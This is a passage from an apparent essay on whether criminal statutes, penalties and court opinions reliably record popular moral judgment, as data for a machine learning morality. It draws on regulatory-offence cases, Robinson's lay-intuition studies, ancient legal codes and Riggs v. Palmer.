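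Court decisions reflect the dispute. In three decisions between 1924 and 1948 that Gray discusses, judges held that selling alcohol illegally was malum prohibitum. An Arizona court decided the same about narcotics in 1937, but courts in Washington and Georgia called the sale of illegal drugs malum in se in the 1970s. Courts have also classified flag burning both ways.

A person can support a drug law without thinking that taking drugs is wrong. Youngjae Lee points out that states often forbid people to possess things because possession might lead to harm later. A conviction also may not show that the person chose to possess anything. According to LAW.co's *State v. Blake* (2021), a summary of another Washington case, police found methamphetamine in the coin pocket of jeans that Shannon Blake had received from a friend. She testified that she had not known it was there. The state's law did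 not require proof that she knew, and the court struck it down because it criminalized wholly innocent conduct. Anyone who uses older Washington possession convictions as moral labels would include people in her position.

The absence of a ban doesn't show moral approval either, as the drowning case illustrated. Gray mentions American polls, reported in 1993, in which 75 percent of people wanted abortion to remain legal and 67 percent thought most abortions immoral. Many people must therefore have held both views.

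### The chemist without a permit

*The Moral Prerequisites of the Criminal Law* opens with a fuller version of the waste case. Rhea, a chemist who has spent decades disposing of hazardous waste for mining companies, now runs the waste unit at Big Bore Inc. The company starts disposing of "stinkum", an invented substance that burns the skin and causes cancer if mishandled but becomes harmless when processed correctly. Rhea has designed such processes many times, and she is impatient with paperwork, so she goes ahead without the required permit. Her disposal is entirely safe and exceeds industry standards.

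If stinkum were on the official list of hazardous wastes, Rhea would have committed a federal crime. Under the US Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, anyone who knowingly disposes of a listed waste without a permit faces up to five years in prison and fines of up to $50,000 per day of violation.

This is a puzzle because, under a traditional principle that Lee and Sarch call the wrongness constraint, the state may make conduct a crime only if it is morally wrong. A criminal conviction conveys society's strongest condemnation, and condemning people who have done nothing wrong is inaccurate and unfair. Lee and Sarch consider three responses: rejecting the constraint, rejecting mala prohibita, or arguing that mala prohibita are wrongful.

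If legislatures always respected the constraint, every criminal statute would at least show that lawmakers thought the conduct wrong. Lee and Sarch find it plausible that lawmakers usually do think so, while allowing that lawmakers may be mistaken. The Heritage Foundation's *The Mistaken Belief That All Strict Liability Crimes Are Morally Objectionable* is more cynical, arguing that when Congress creates a regulatory crime, moral evaluation "may be" the last thing on members' minds, after they have dealt with the interest groups and the cost. If that is often true, it is a serious problem for the argument Nay takes from McAdams, because legislators cannot aggregate the public's moral views on a question they did not treat as moral.

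Suppose that Carl also disposes of stinkum without a permit, but tips it into a stream. Suppose that Dana has a permit but carelessly poisons a stream too. Under the permit rule, Rhea and Carl are guilty and Dana is not, though she may well be guilty of a different offence. A machine trained to predict convictions for the permit offence could get every case right by checking for the permit and ignoring the poison. Morally, it would have learned almost exactly the wrong lesson, since Carl and Dana did something terrible and Rhea, at worst, did something minor.

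### Whether breaking such a rule is wrong

One answer is that Rhea did wrong because people have a duty to obey the law. Much of the philosophical writing on this duty is sceptical, but as Youngjae Lee points out, the sceptics mostly attack a duty to obey every law on every occasion. There could still be a duty to obey this one. Lee starts from the philosopher John Rawls's view that people have a natural duty to support and comply with just institutions that apply to them. If the permit system is reasonably just, Rhea has a reason to comply that doesn't depend on whether her disposal is safe.

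Such a reason to obey need not be decisive. *The Right to Disobey*, a review of the legal philosopher Kent Greenawalt's work, maintains that disobedience can be morally justified, but only when the reasons for it outweigh the reasons for obeying. Rhea's reason is that she finds the forms tedious, which seems too weak. She would have a much stronger case if the waste were leaking and she had to act before the permit arrived.

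If this explanation is right, however, a moral learner gets very little from mala prohibita. The wrong in each of them is disobedience, so a thousand convictions for different regulatory offences would teach it only that people should obey reasonably just laws, and nothing about what people value in the handling of waste.

Others would say that Rhea is unfair to those who comply. Like everyone else, she benefits from living in a place where people control dangerous waste, but she leaves other companies to spend the time and money on permits. The same argument explains why tax evasion seems worse than many other regulatory offences, because the evader's gain is other people's loss. The argument is weaker against Rhea. Her disposal is better than the industry requires, so she may be spending more on safety than her competitors, and the only burden she escapes is the paperwork. That is somewhat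 unfair, but probably not enough to justify a five-year sentence.

Rhea may also have been wrong to trust her own judgment. Lee considers a driver who exceeds the speed limit because he believes he is driving safely, and suggests that he may be at fault for giving too little weight to the information the limit provides. Many people are confident but mistaken, and a confident person usually can't tell whether he is one of them. This seems a strong argument against most people who would skip the permit, but it is hardest to use against Rhea, who knows as much about stinkum as anyone who would review her application. She could reply that it shows why the law should make no exception for experts, who are difficult to identify, but not that a real expert does wrong. Lee accepts something similar about his driver, since he goes on to assume that the man's belief is reasonable and asks whether he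 still does anything wrong.

The last possibility is that Rhea did nothing wrong. The Heritage Foundation's *Retribution and Overcriminalization* holds that many mala prohibita criminalise morally innocuous conduct, often without requiring proof of a guilty mind, and that punishing people for it is unjust. *Rethinking the Wrongness Constraint on Criminalisation* (2017) argues instead that criminalising innocent conduct is presumptively wrong but can be permissible when there are sufficiently good reasons, as there are for some over-inclusive laws.

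Lee and Sarch give an example of an over-inclusive law. In the United Kingdom it is an offence to possess an article in circumstances that raise a reasonable suspicion of a terrorist purpose. Their character Jessica has a box of tools that she plans to give her son, who turns out to be planning an attack. She has only vague worries about his friends, but she could face up to fifteen years in prison unless she can prove that her own purpose was innocent. Whether one defends such a law as necessary or attacks it as unjust, a conviction under it could be legally correct even if the defendant did nothing morally wrong.

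Lee returns to the subject in *Mala Prohibita, the Wrongfulness Constraint, and the Problem of Overcriminalization* (2022). He concludes that it is often difficult to show that committing a malum prohibitum offence is not wrongful, because the offence's defenders have so many arguments to choose from. He therefore doubts that the wrongness constraint can do much to limit the growth of criminal law. It also means that philosophers are unlikely to give dataset builders an agreed list of offences that are not wrong to commit and can be left out. But on all these views, any wrong Rhea did was against the permit scheme or the people who keep to it, and none of them implies that disposing of the stinkum was itself wrong.

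### Should courts drop the distinction?

Gray thinks courts should stop using the distinction. He argues that a judge who decides whether an offence is malum in se is applying personal moral views that nobody voted for, and that the results in past cases have been unpredictable. If intent should be an element of a crime, the legislature can write it into the statute. He also finds the distinction illogical because either acts are wrong because society forbids them, or society forbids them because they are wrong, and he says that one explanation must cover every offence from murder to speeding.

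There seems to be no need to choose between the two explanations. Murder can be illegal because it is wrong, while Rhea's disposal, if it is wrong, can be wrong because it is illegal. Both explanations can even apply to one offence, such as driving dangerously above the speed limit. Green (2015), in *Conceptual Utility of Malum Prohibitum*, goes further and argues that every real offence is partly malum in se and partly malum prohibitum. One might be 80 percent the first and 20 percent the second, and another the reverse. On this view, regulatory offences can have real moral content, and part of the moral content of an ordinary crime can depend on law.

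Green's proposal fits Gray's evidence fairly well. If offences lie on a scale and courts have to classify each one as either malum in se or malum prohibitum, courts should disagree most about those near the middle, such as drunk driving. But the scale does not remove the disagreement, because someone still has to decide whether drunk driving is 80 percent malum in se or 40, and judges who disagree about the classification would presumably disagree about the percentage too.

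Ireland, dissenting in *Anderson*, also noted that courts had sometimes reasoned in a circle. They held that an offence required no bad intent because it was malum prohibitum, but they had called it malum prohibitum because it had no intent requirement. Washington dealt with this problem by keeping the distinction but reducing its importance. Since *State v. Bash* (1996), it has been one of eight factors that the state's courts use to decide whether a crime requires proof of a guilty mind, along with others such as the harshness of the penalty and whether the statute would catch innocent people.

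Gray's argument is about who should make moral judgments in a legal system. He does not deny that criminal law rests on morality, and he says that legislatures should debate moral questions when they make it. So even if every court took his advice, anyone who wanted to learn morality from the law would still have to separate the moral parts of each rule from the rest. This would be harder than it is now, because judges would no longer record their own attempts to do so.

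He also claims that legislatures come closer to the public's morality than individual judges do, though imperfectly. He cites the 1994 elections, when voters gave Republicans control of both houses of Congress. Those elections show that voters can replace a legislature, but, like McAdams's argument, they are little evidence about obscure offences, because few people can have chosen a candidate over waste permits.

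### How much criminal law is regulatory?

A designer could perhaps ignore regulatory offences if they were rare, but nobody seems to have produced a sound count. The Heritage Foundation's *The Need for a Mistake of Law Defense as a Response to Overcriminalization* puts the total for the United States at thousands of offences in federal statutes and "hundreds of thousands" in federal regulations. These figures are very round, and the paper uses them to argue for a new defence. *Six Questions About Overcriminalization* (2023) reports that academics and practitioners across nearly the whole political spectrum accept that there is too much criminal law, particularly in the United States, but this agreement does not show how many offences there are.

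A better count would first need a definition of an offence. As Youngjae Lee explains, Congress typically authorises an agency to write regulations and then makes it a crime to violate some of them. If one statute does this for 400 regulations, a researcher could count one offence or 400, and that choice would affect the results more than almost anything else. The total also would not show how much of the law lacks moral content, because a regulatory offence is not necessarily malum prohibitum, or wrong only because it is prohibited. Releasing toxic waste that makes people ill, for example, is a regulatory offence that is also wrong in itself.

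For a machine that learns from court records, how often each rule comes up matters more than how many rules there are. A regulation that no prosecutor has ever used adds nothing to the data, while a single speed limit on a busy road can add thousands of convictions a year, some of dangerous drivers and some of people like Lee's careful driver.

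## How closely law matches public moral judgment

Separating the moral parts of the law from the rest would not show whose morality they reflect. Legislators may have forbidden what they thought wrong, or what voters thought wrong a century ago. Researchers have tested how closely the law matches public judgment by describing crimes to people without legal training and comparing their judgments with one another and with the penalties in actual criminal codes.

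Most of this work concerns criminal law, and the legal scholar Paul Robinson took part in much of it. Robinson argues that criminal law should follow the public's shared intuitions about what offenders deserve, an idea he calls "empirical desert". His proposal depends on people sharing these intuitions, and it is most urgent if the law currently ignores them. His studies find that people do share them and that the law does ignore them. Because both findings support his own proposal, the few studies by other researchers deserve close attention.

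### Agreement about which crimes are worse

Robinson and Kurzban (2007), in *Concordance & Conflict in Intuitions of Justice*, asked people to rank 24 short stories about an offender called John by how much punishment he deserved. In one of the mildest, John pays for an all-you-can-eat buffet and takes two whole pies home for a friend, against the owner's rules. In one of the worst, he kidnaps an eight-year-old girl for ransom, tortures her, and kills her after her parents have paid. Nearly everyone put the stories in the same order.

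The usual measure of this kind of agreement is Kendall's coefficient of concordance, or W. Suppose that m people each rank n cases. Add up the ranks that each case receives, and let S be the sum of the squared differences between those totals and their average. Then:

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

W is 1 if everyone ranks the cases in the same order and 0 if every case's ranks add up to the same total. For example, if two people rank assault, robbery and murder in that order and a third swaps assault and robbery, W is 0.78.

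*Undemocratic Crimes* (Robinson and Wilt, 2021) reports that W in Robinson and Kurzban's experiment was 0.95 for people who did the task in person and 0.88 for people who did it online. For comparison, *The Origins of Shared Intuitions of Justice* (Jones, Robinson and Kurzban, 2007) cites a W of 0.95 for people judging the brightness of groups of spots, 0.52 for readers of travel magazines ranking eight destinations, and 0.095 for economists ranking the top twenty journals in their field.

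These comparisons are a little unfair to the economists, because the journals they ranked were all near the top of the profession, while John's crimes ran from stealing pies to murdering a child. A list that varied includes many pairs that are easy to order, which raises W. The harder decisions in writing a criminal code are about offences of similar seriousness.

Two critics of Robinson's theory, Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein (2013), repeated part of the experiment in *Putting Desert in Its Place*. They arranged twelve of the stories in six pairs and asked 530 people online which offender in each pair should get more punishment. Among the 264 people who read the stories unchanged, the majority choices matched the original ranking, and W was 0.836. But in four of the six pairs, between a fifth and a quarter of these people disagreed with the majority. For example, a quarter wanted more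 punishment for stealing a drill than for stealing a microwave. So W can be high even when a sizable minority disagrees about cases that rank close together.

People also agree less about offences outside what Robinson and Kurzban call the core, which consists of physical aggression, taking things without consent and deception in transactions. In a second experiment, they found that people disagreed considerably about how to rank twelve more disputed cases. These included drunk driving, drugs and late-term abortion, according to a review in the online journal Jotwell. Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein report that they also included prostitution and, more surprisingly, rape. Rape is surely physical aggression, so people seem to disagree about some offences within the core too.

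Robinson and Wilt report that the kinds of offence in the 24 core stories account for 94.9 percent of offences committed in the United States. If so, the area of agreement covers most of what criminal courts deal with. But the figure must depend on which offences the count includes, since nobody records every unreported cash payment or speeding driver.

Braman, Kahan and Hoffman (2010), in *A Core of Agreement*, argue that the emphasis on universal intuitions is misleading. They accept that people in different cultures judge wrongdoing with largely the same mental equipment, but hold that the judgments themselves vary significantly between cultural groups. Two people might agree that assault is worse than petty theft, for instance, but disagree about whether a father who slaps his teenage son has committed an assault. If many disagreements are like this, asking people to rank short, clear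 stories will miss them, because the writer has already settled what happened and whether the character had any excuse.

### Agreement on order, disagreement on amount

A person can rank robbery above theft without having a view on how many years a robber should serve. According to Jones and colleagues, a society first chooses the punishment for its worst crime, which could be death, life in prison or fifteen years, and then ranks all other crimes below it by blameworthiness. They attribute the ranking to shared intuitions, while the number of years for each crime depends on the maximum the society chose.

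When Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein also asked the same people to choose a punishment for each story from thirty options, ranging from no liability to the death penalty, agreement largely disappeared. For a story about a baby who died in a car, the average sentence was twelve years, but about 95 percent of answers fell between two weeks and death, and only 14.5 percent of people chose the most common answer. For a robbery with a beating, the average was four years, and the same share of answers fell between no punishment and thirteen years. People agreed more at the extremes, with half giving the same answer for the stolen pies and two-thirds for the murdered child.

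A six-year sentence for burglary is some evidence that people in that country think burglary is worse than crimes that carry four years, but poor evidence that they think it deserves six. A machine that learned from penalties would do best to use them only to rank crimes within a single legal code. If it compared sentence lengths across countries, it would probably mistake a lower maximum for a more relaxed attitude to crime.

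Even the order may not measure how wrong an act is. The other 266 people in Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein's experiment read versions of the stories with extra facts about what John had done before or afterwards. When they learned that the man who stole the drill had already served time for a similar theft, the share who wanted to punish him more than the man who stole the microwave rose from 25 to 81 percent. When a man who head-butted someone at a football game later completed an anger management course, most people no longer wanted to punish him more than a man who slapped someone in a store.

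People adjusted John's punishment because the anger management course made him less dangerous, or perhaps showed that he was sorry, even though it did not make the head-butt any less wrong. Extra facts of this kind made much less difference in the pairs about killings. Robinson and Wilt cite an experiment in which 97 percent of people deciding on a punishment first asked for information about what the offender deserved, rather than about deterrence or future danger. Both results make sense if people start from what the offender deserves and then, for less serious crimes, consider other things. Judges do this too, so sentences for theft and minor assault are a less direct measure of moral judgment than sentences for murder.

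### Penalties in ancient codes

If people today share the sense that lawmakers in distant societies had of which crimes are worse, their ratings of crimes should match the order of those lawmakers' penalties. Daniel Sznycer and Carlton Patrick tested this in 2020. As *Hammurabi in the genome* describes, they asked people to rate the seriousness of offences from the Laws of Eshnunna, a Mesopotamian code about 3,800 years old, without showing them the penalties. Other participants rated offences from China's Tang Code, which is about 1,400 years old. For both codes, people tended to give higher ratings to the offences that were punished more heavily.

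The participants came from the United States and India, and the researchers also tested Pennsylvania's modern code, according to the University of Central Florida's *New study offers clues to origin of laws*. Some participants set prison sentences instead of rating how serious the offenses were. The analysis left out anyone who had attended law school, according to The Conversation's *Intuitions about justice are a consistent part of human nature*. The ratings matched the penalties substantially but not perfectly.

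Monarchs ruled Eshnunna and Tang China, so their codes, like the invented dictator's, seem to be evidence of popular morality despite lacking democratic authority. But the test, like the ranking experiments, is about order, so a correlation between ratings and penalties doesn't show that people today would forbid the same acts, accept the same excuses or approve of the same punishments. The Conversation's example of a cultural difference is a Tang law on masters who killed their slaves. Even if modern participants' ratings matched the penalties in such a law, its legislator thought that one person could own another.

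Wee, Sznycer and Krems (2025) extended this work to laws about injuries in *Laws about bodily damage originate from shared intuitions*. They registered their plan in advance and used five codes from very different cultures and periods, including the Law of Æthelberht, from Kent in about 600, and the Guta lag, from the Swedish island of Gotland in about 1220. They explain the common pattern by proposing that body parts differ in how much they contribute to what a person can do, and that people everywhere have a sense of those differences. This agreement is impressive, but it is mostly about harm. A code that sets a higher price on a thumb than on a little finger shows how much people value thumbs, but a machine would need another source to learn when injuring one is wrong.

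### Rules that the public would change

Criminal codes also contain general rules about who is responsible for a crime and what counts as an excuse. These rules decide many cases, and they match lay judgment less well than the ranking of crimes does. Robinson and Darley, in *Justice, Liability, and Blame* (1995), reported eighteen studies that compared American codes with ordinary people's judgments on subjects such as self-defence, insanity, duress and causing death by accident during another crime. They found many important differences.

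One of them concerns the invented drowning case. Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein report that participants, on average, wanted to punish people for failing to act even when they had no legal duty to. This gives some support to the guess that many people would condemn the bystander who kept his rope, and even want the criminal law to condemn him. Participants also wanted to punish people who recklessly helped with a crime, though the codes would not. The codes treat someone who helped on purpose as if he had committed the crime himself, but participants did not want to.

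Under the felony murder rule, a person who causes a death while committing a serious crime such as robbery is guilty of murder, even if he did not mean to kill anyone. The codes apply the same label to every such death, but Robinson reports in *Principles of Adjudication* that ordinary people chose lower sentences for offenders whose connection with the death was more remote. A felony murder conviction may therefore cover both a robber whose gun goes off in a struggle and one whose part in the death most people would think minor.

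The law is also harsher than public judgment about mental illness. Kansas and four other states have largely abolished the insanity defence, so mental illness helps a defendant there only if it kept him from having the state of mind the crime requires. Thirty states let a defendant present evidence that he could not understand what he was doing, but not that he could not control himself. In a study that Robinson and Wilt describe, between 66 and 92 percent of people, depending on the facts, imposed no liability on offenders with either problem.

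People's views on punishing repeat offenders seem inconsistent. Under a "three strikes" law, a third serious conviction typically brings a life sentence. When researchers asked people in Ohio whether they would support such a law, 88.4 percent said yes. The same people then read what looked like a newspaper report of a man who had committed his third serious crime, and chose a punishment for him. Only 16.9 percent chose life in prison, and 86.4 percent chose less than thirty years.

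Robinson and Wilt treat the answer about the man as people's true judgment, and conclude that three-strikes laws conflict with public morality. That seems right if the question is what this man deserves. But someone could, without contradiction, support the law as protection against dangerous people and still think it too harsh on some of the people sentenced under it. Critics have also accused Robinson of relying on intuitions at one convenient level of abstraction. The Ohio results show how much the level of abstraction affects people's answers, but they do not settle which level should count as the public's view.

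The Ohio study also shows a limit of McAdams's argument about legislators and polls. Political scientists call a policy congruent with public opinion if the majority says it wants that policy. A three-strikes law in Ohio would have been highly congruent, and legislators who read the poll would have been right to expect approval. Yet most voters would have rejected the law's result in the case they read about. The argument can therefore explain the statute and still be a poor guide to people's judgments about particular offenders.

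Prison sentences lengthened for earlier convictions could badly mislead a machine. In 1997 a Louisiana court convicted Fair Wayne Bryant of trying to steal a pair of hedge clippers and, because he had earlier convictions, gave him life in prison. The state's Supreme Court upheld the sentence in 2020. A model that measured wrongness by sentence length, and had no data on his earlier convictions, would treat the attempted theft as if it were as wrong as murder.

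### Offence grades in Pennsylvania and New Jersey

American codes usually sort offences into grades and give each grade a maximum sentence. Robinson and his students ran two studies to test whether a state's residents would sort its offences the same way. In the first, for the Pennsylvania legislature in 2009, the students found nearly a hundred significant differences between the law's grades and residents' expectations, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Penn Law students present research to Pa. legislature on penalties* (2010). Residents mostly wanted less punishment than the law prescribed, according to the Drug Policy Alliance, which campaigns for more lenient drug laws.

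Robinson, Levenson and colleagues (2011) describe the method more fully in *Report on Offense Grading In New Jersey*. They surveyed 222 residents online about 108 offences. Each resident saw a table of familiar crimes at seven levels of seriousness, from annoying someone with anonymous phone calls at 2 am to murdering a child. They then read a concrete example of each offence and chose the level it belonged to, or said it deserved no criminal punishment. The researchers compared the average answer for each offence with its grade in the law. The table below gives some of the largest differences they found.

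| Conduct | Maximum sentence for the grade residents chose | Maximum sentence under New Jersey law |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a bottle of ketchup in a supermarket and putting it back | 30 days | 5 years |
| Pulling a driver out of a car at a red light and driving it away | 5 years | 30 years |
| Paying a builder $80,000 without the proper taxes | 6 months | 10 years |
| A lawyer giving secret transcripts to a gang so that it can attack an informant | 10 years | 18 months |
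| A utility company knowingly importing enriched uranium | 10 years | 18 months |

The law was too harsh by residents' standards in the first three cases and too lenient in the last two. Residents also distinguished between offences that the law grades the same. For example, they thought winning at a casino by hiding cards in one's sleeve was worse than winning with a calculator programmed to count cards.

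The middle column gives the legal maximum for the familiar crime that residents matched to each offence, not the sentence they thought right. They matched the carjacking to slashing someone's shoulder with a knife, which carries a maximum of five years, but they might have thought five years too long or too short for both. The table of familiar crimes came from New Jersey's own code, so the survey tested how well the other offences fitted the code's ranking of those crimes, not whether that ranking was correct. The ranking experiments suggest that it probably is.

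Averages also hide disagreement. On average, residents put the untaxed payment to the builder at about the level of a minor theft, but the standard deviation was 1.5 grades, so many of them must have placed it well above or below that. They agreed much more about the carjacking, which had a standard deviation of 0.66. The average for the builder's payment is therefore weaker evidence of a shared judgment than the average for the carjacking, although the report presents both the same way.

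The sample did not represent the state's population. Nearly two-thirds of the residents were under 35, only 1 percent were 65 or older, and self-described liberals outnumbered conservatives by almost two to one. The New Jersey chapter of the Drug Policy Alliance helped pay for the study. These facts might help explain any leniency about growing marijuana, but they don't explain why people would take a lawyer's betrayal of an informant more seriously than the law does.

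These results also don't show what percentage of laws match public opinion, because the researchers deliberately wrote one mild and one severe example for each of eleven offences they suspected were too broad. The ketchup story is presumably a harmless act covered by a law meant for people who tamper with food. Residents who thought it trivial might well have supported the law's maximum penalty for someone who put poison in the bottle. Some of the mismatch therefore comes from badly drafted statutes rather than moral disagreement.

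Bad drafting seems to be common. New Jersey's code began in 1979 with 243 graded offences, and by the time of the report it had 650, with another 904 elsewhere in the state's laws. Legislators usually considered one new offence at a time. In 1993, for example, they made carjacking a first-degree crime, although the robbery law already covered it as a second-degree crime. Robinson made the same complaint about Pennsylvania in Penn Today's *University of Pennsylvania Law School Professor and Students Aid Pennsylvania Lawmakers* (2009), which reported that state's results.

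Robinson and Wilt list four reasons why elected legislatures pass criminal laws that conflict with public judgment. Legislators may be mistaken about what people think. They may be under pressure from interest groups. They may decide that deterring crime or locking up dangerous people matters more than giving offenders what they deserve. Or they may avoid a controversial choice by writing a vague or broad rule and leaving prosecutors and judges to decide. Only in the first case are legislators trying to record the public's moral judgment, so a machine that read statutes as reports of popular morality would misinterpret the laws produced in the other three.

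### Laws that outlive their support

New Jersey's carjacking law also shows how a statute's penalty can depend on when it was passed. Robinson and colleagues point out that legislators often respond to a crime while it is in the news, when people temporarily think it worse than they normally would. The grade stays in the code after the alarm passes, so the penalty may reflect a brief reaction rather than people's usual judgment. The next legislature then has to decide whether to grade a new offence by the old standard or the inflated one.

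Other laws reflect attitudes that were once stable and then faded. Every American state once had a sodomy law, which made sex between men a crime and often covered other acts too. Most states had dropped theirs by 2003, when the Supreme Court struck down those that remained. These laws could last because police seldom enforced them against private conduct, and a legislator who proposed repeal risked seeming to endorse what they forbade. A sodomy law still in force in 2002 is therefore weak evidence of what people in that state thought at the time. The date of the court's decision does not show when public support ended either, because the judges did not need a majority of voters to agree.

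The marital exemption in rape law is an older example. Under English common law, a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife, on the theory that she had given permanent consent by marrying him. The rule is usually traced to the seventeenth-century judge Matthew Hale, and American states inherited it. English courts abandoned it only in 1991.

Time lag explains why the exemption was still there in the 1980s, but not why it existed in the first place. When it took hold, women could neither vote nor become judges. Even if the exemption matched the opinion of everyone with any influence over the law, that group left out the people it affected most. Sodomy laws excluded people in a different way. Gay men could vote, but a gay man who argued against the law in public came close to confessing to a crime.

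A designer who wants to correct for lag can favour recent statutes, as Nay suggests, look for laws that nobody enforces, or check old laws against recent surveys. None of these methods would correct for exclusion, because a law can be recent, popular and enforced while the people it harms have no say in it. A survey of voters at the time might have shown support for the marital exemption. Neither statutes nor surveys can settle who counts as part of the society whose morality the machine is learning, so someone would have to decide. The Tang law on slaves raises the same problem.

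### When law changes opinion

Comparing law with public opinion tests the law only if that opinion is independent of it, and people may think something is wrong partly because it is illegal. Robinson's theory partly depends on this influence. He argues that when people trust the criminal law, it can influence their moral norms, especially when they are unsure whether conduct deserves condemnation.

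Some experimental evidence supports part of this claim. In one study that Robinson and Wilt describe, researchers asked people whether they would take a conviction as a reliable sign that the defendant had done something truly condemnable, and the length of a sentence as a sign of how serious the offence was. After the researchers told them about cases in which the legal system had failed to do justice, people were less willing to draw these conclusions or to help the police. In a second study, three groups were given different amounts of this kind of information, and the groups that heard more lost more confidence.

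The results suggest that people ordinarily treat law as evidence about morality, much as Nay wants a machine to. But participants reported how far they trusted the law as a guide, and the researchers did not show that a particular law had changed anyone's mind about whether an act was wrong. Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein are also sceptical about practical effects. In their own experiments, they found little evidence, especially after some time had passed, that people lose respect for law or become more willing to break it when its punishments differ from the ones they would choose.

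Same-sex marriage shows why a law's influence on public opinion is difficult to measure. Support in the United States had been rising for years when the Supreme Court required every state to allow such marriages in 2015, and it was higher a few years later. The ruling may have persuaded some people, but the causes of the earlier rise presumably continued as well. To separate the ruling's effect from those causes, a researcher would need to question people shortly before and after the ruling, or compare states that changed their laws at different times.

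The wording of the questions would matter too, because a ruling can change people's beliefs about what others think, which psychologists call perceived norms, without changing their own moral views. Suppose a man disapproves of same-sex marriage and thinks most of his neighbours do too. After the ruling he may conclude that most people now accept it, while disapproving as much as before. His answer to a survey question about whether same-sex marriage is "generally acceptable these days" would change, but his answer to a question about his own moral view would not. If a machine's designer checked the law against answers to the first kind of question, the law might appear to match popular morality when it had only changed people's impression of it.

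A match between law and public opinion can help a designer predict what people think now, even if the law shaped their opinions. But if it did, the match is weaker evidence that law reliably records moral judgments people formed for themselves. Agreement between a law and a survey is more informative if the survey came before the law.

The worry is probably smallest for the core crimes. Jones and colleagues argue that agreement about these crimes comes largely from human evolution. If people simply learned their intuitions from their surroundings, they argue, groups would differ much more than researchers have found. Law could still have an influence. Jones and Kurzban also accept that social environment plays a crucial role in how each person's intuitions develop, as Braman and colleagues note with approval, and law is part of that environment.

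The ancient codes are better evidence that people's moral judgments are independent of the law. Sznycer and Patrick's participants had never lived under the laws of Eshnunna or Tang China, so those laws could have shaped their judgments only very indirectly, through later traditions. A similar test is hard to run on a modern licensing scheme or drug law, because no ancient code has a comparable rule and many survey respondents will have lived under the modern rule all their lives.

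## What court decisions reveal and leave out

A criminal code gives the penalty for an offence but rarely the reason for it. A judge who writes an opinion has to give reasons, which makes court decisions attractive to anyone who wants a machine to learn why people judge as they do. But few disputes lead to a written opinion. Someone has to complain about the conduct, then sue or prosecute, then go to trial instead of settling or accepting a guilty plea, and often appeal. Cases drop out at every stage, and procedural rules affect how the rest end.

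### Reasons, distinctions and standards

Judges write for critical readers. The losing side looks for mistakes, a higher court may reverse the decision, and other lawyers will quote the reasoning in disputes the judge never imagined. A judge who ruled for a landlord because she liked his manners would have to give a different reason in writing, one she was prepared to apply to other landlords.

The reason a judge gives may not be her real one, since people often find respectable reasons for conclusions they reached in some other way. Even an insincere reason can still help a machine learn popular morality, because it shows what she expected her readers to accept. But most of her readers are lawyers, who may accept reasons that other people would find strange.

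Judges also use their opinions to explain why similar cases came out differently. Suppose two tenants stop paying rent. One spent the money on a holiday, and the other stopped because her ceiling had collapsed and the landlord had ignored her letters. If a court orders only the first to pay in full, the judge will normally explain that the landlord's failure counts in the second tenant's favour. A machine given only the rule "tenants must pay rent" would not learn that the landlord's conduct matters. Researchers have built formal models of precedent from comparisons like this one.

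Some legal terms require the judge to make a value judgment. The law of negligence requires reasonable care. Many contracts carry a duty of good faith, which roughly means dealing honestly and not undermining the bargain. A court can also refuse to enforce an unconscionable contract, usually one in which one side had little real choice and the terms heavily favoured the other. If a lender gets a man to sign a form he can't read, and the form lets the lender take all his furniture after one missed payment, a judge who calls the contract unconscionable has to explain what was wrong with it. The judge might point to the hidden clause, the pressure to sign, or a penalty out of proportion to the debt. A few hundred such opinions would describe in some detail what it means to take advantage of someone.

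The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2009), in *Judges as moral reasoners*, notes that the US Constitution tells judges to decide whether bail is excessive and whether punishments are cruel. Judges also make value judgments when they reject a reading of a statute as absurd or decide that an earlier case is relevantly similar to the one before them.

Legal vocabulary alone is a poor guide to where judges are making moral judgments. In *Automated Classification of Modes of Moral Reasoning in Judicial Decisions*, Mainali, Meier and colleagues used 25 philosophy papers to train a program to distinguish consequentialist reasoning, which judges acts by their results, from deontological reasoning, which judges them by duties and norms. The program classified held-out passages with over 90 percent accuracy. But when they ran it on US circuit court opinions from 1883 to 2013, the paragraphs it most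 confidently called deontological included one about customs duties and one about an insurer's duty to defend a customer in court. It classified a paragraph about the meaning of "code" in a patent as consequentialist.

The program also detected a jump in consequentialist reasoning in the 1930s. Mainali and colleagues suggest that the Depression may have changed judges' attitudes, but they acknowledge that judges may just have used words such as "code" and "rule" more often as more cases depended on statutes. A current language model would probably not mistake an import tax for a moral obligation. The insurer's duty is harder to classify because keeping a promise to a customer has some moral content, but the exact scope of the promise has very little.

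### The grandson who poisoned his grandfather

In 1880 Francis Palmer, who owned a farm in New York, made a will that left small sums to his two daughters and most of the rest to his grandson Elmer. He later showed some intention of changing it. In 1882 Elmer, who was sixteen, killed him with poison. The daughters sued to stop Elmer from inheriting, and New York's highest court decided the case, *Riggs v. Palmer*, in 1889.

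The statutes on wills made no exception for murderers. Judge Earl, who wrote for the majority, conceded that if he read them literally they gave Elmer the property. But he argued that a judge should read a statute as its makers would have if asked about the case, and that no legislator would have wanted a murderer to profit. Earl mentioned a law in Bologna that severely punished anyone who drew blood in the streets. A court there had held that it did not apply to a barber who opened a vein in the street. He also argued that some old maxims of the common law, including the maxim that no one may "take advantage of his own wrong", limit every statute and contract.

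Earl's comparisons are as useful to a moral learner as the maxim. He compared Elmer to a man who murders someone to collect on a life insurance policy, a man who sets fire to his own insured building, and a man who obtains a will by fraud. None of them may keep the proceeds. Earl also explained the principle's limit. The court was only preventing Elmer from gaining by his crime, not imposing an extra punishment by taking property he already owned. A dataset that recorded only "judgment for the daughters" would omit both the comparisons and the limit.

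Judge Gray dissented on legal grounds. He wrote that if fairness could decide the case, he would not hesitate to accept views that "commend themselves to the conscience". But the legislature had listed the ways of revoking a will, and murder by the heir was not among them. He added that the criminal law had already dealt with the crime. So the judges seem to have agreed about the morality of the case and disagreed about the law. If Gray had persuaded his colleagues, the record would show a win for Elmer, even though perhaps none of the judges thought he deserved the inheritance. A North Carolina court had reached a similar result, letting a woman who was an accessory to her husband's murder keep her widow's share of his property. Earl refused to follow that decision.

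Ronald Dworkin made the case famous in legal philosophy by using it in "The Model of Rules" (1967) to distinguish rules from principles. A rule either applies or doesn't. If a will needs two witnesses and has one, it is invalid. A principle has weight, and a judge may have to balance it against others. The law sometimes lets people profit from their own wrongs. In many places, for example, someone who occupies another person's land for long enough without permission becomes its owner. Dworkin argued that this doesn't refute the principle in *Riggs*, because a principle can be outweighed in one case and still count in the next.

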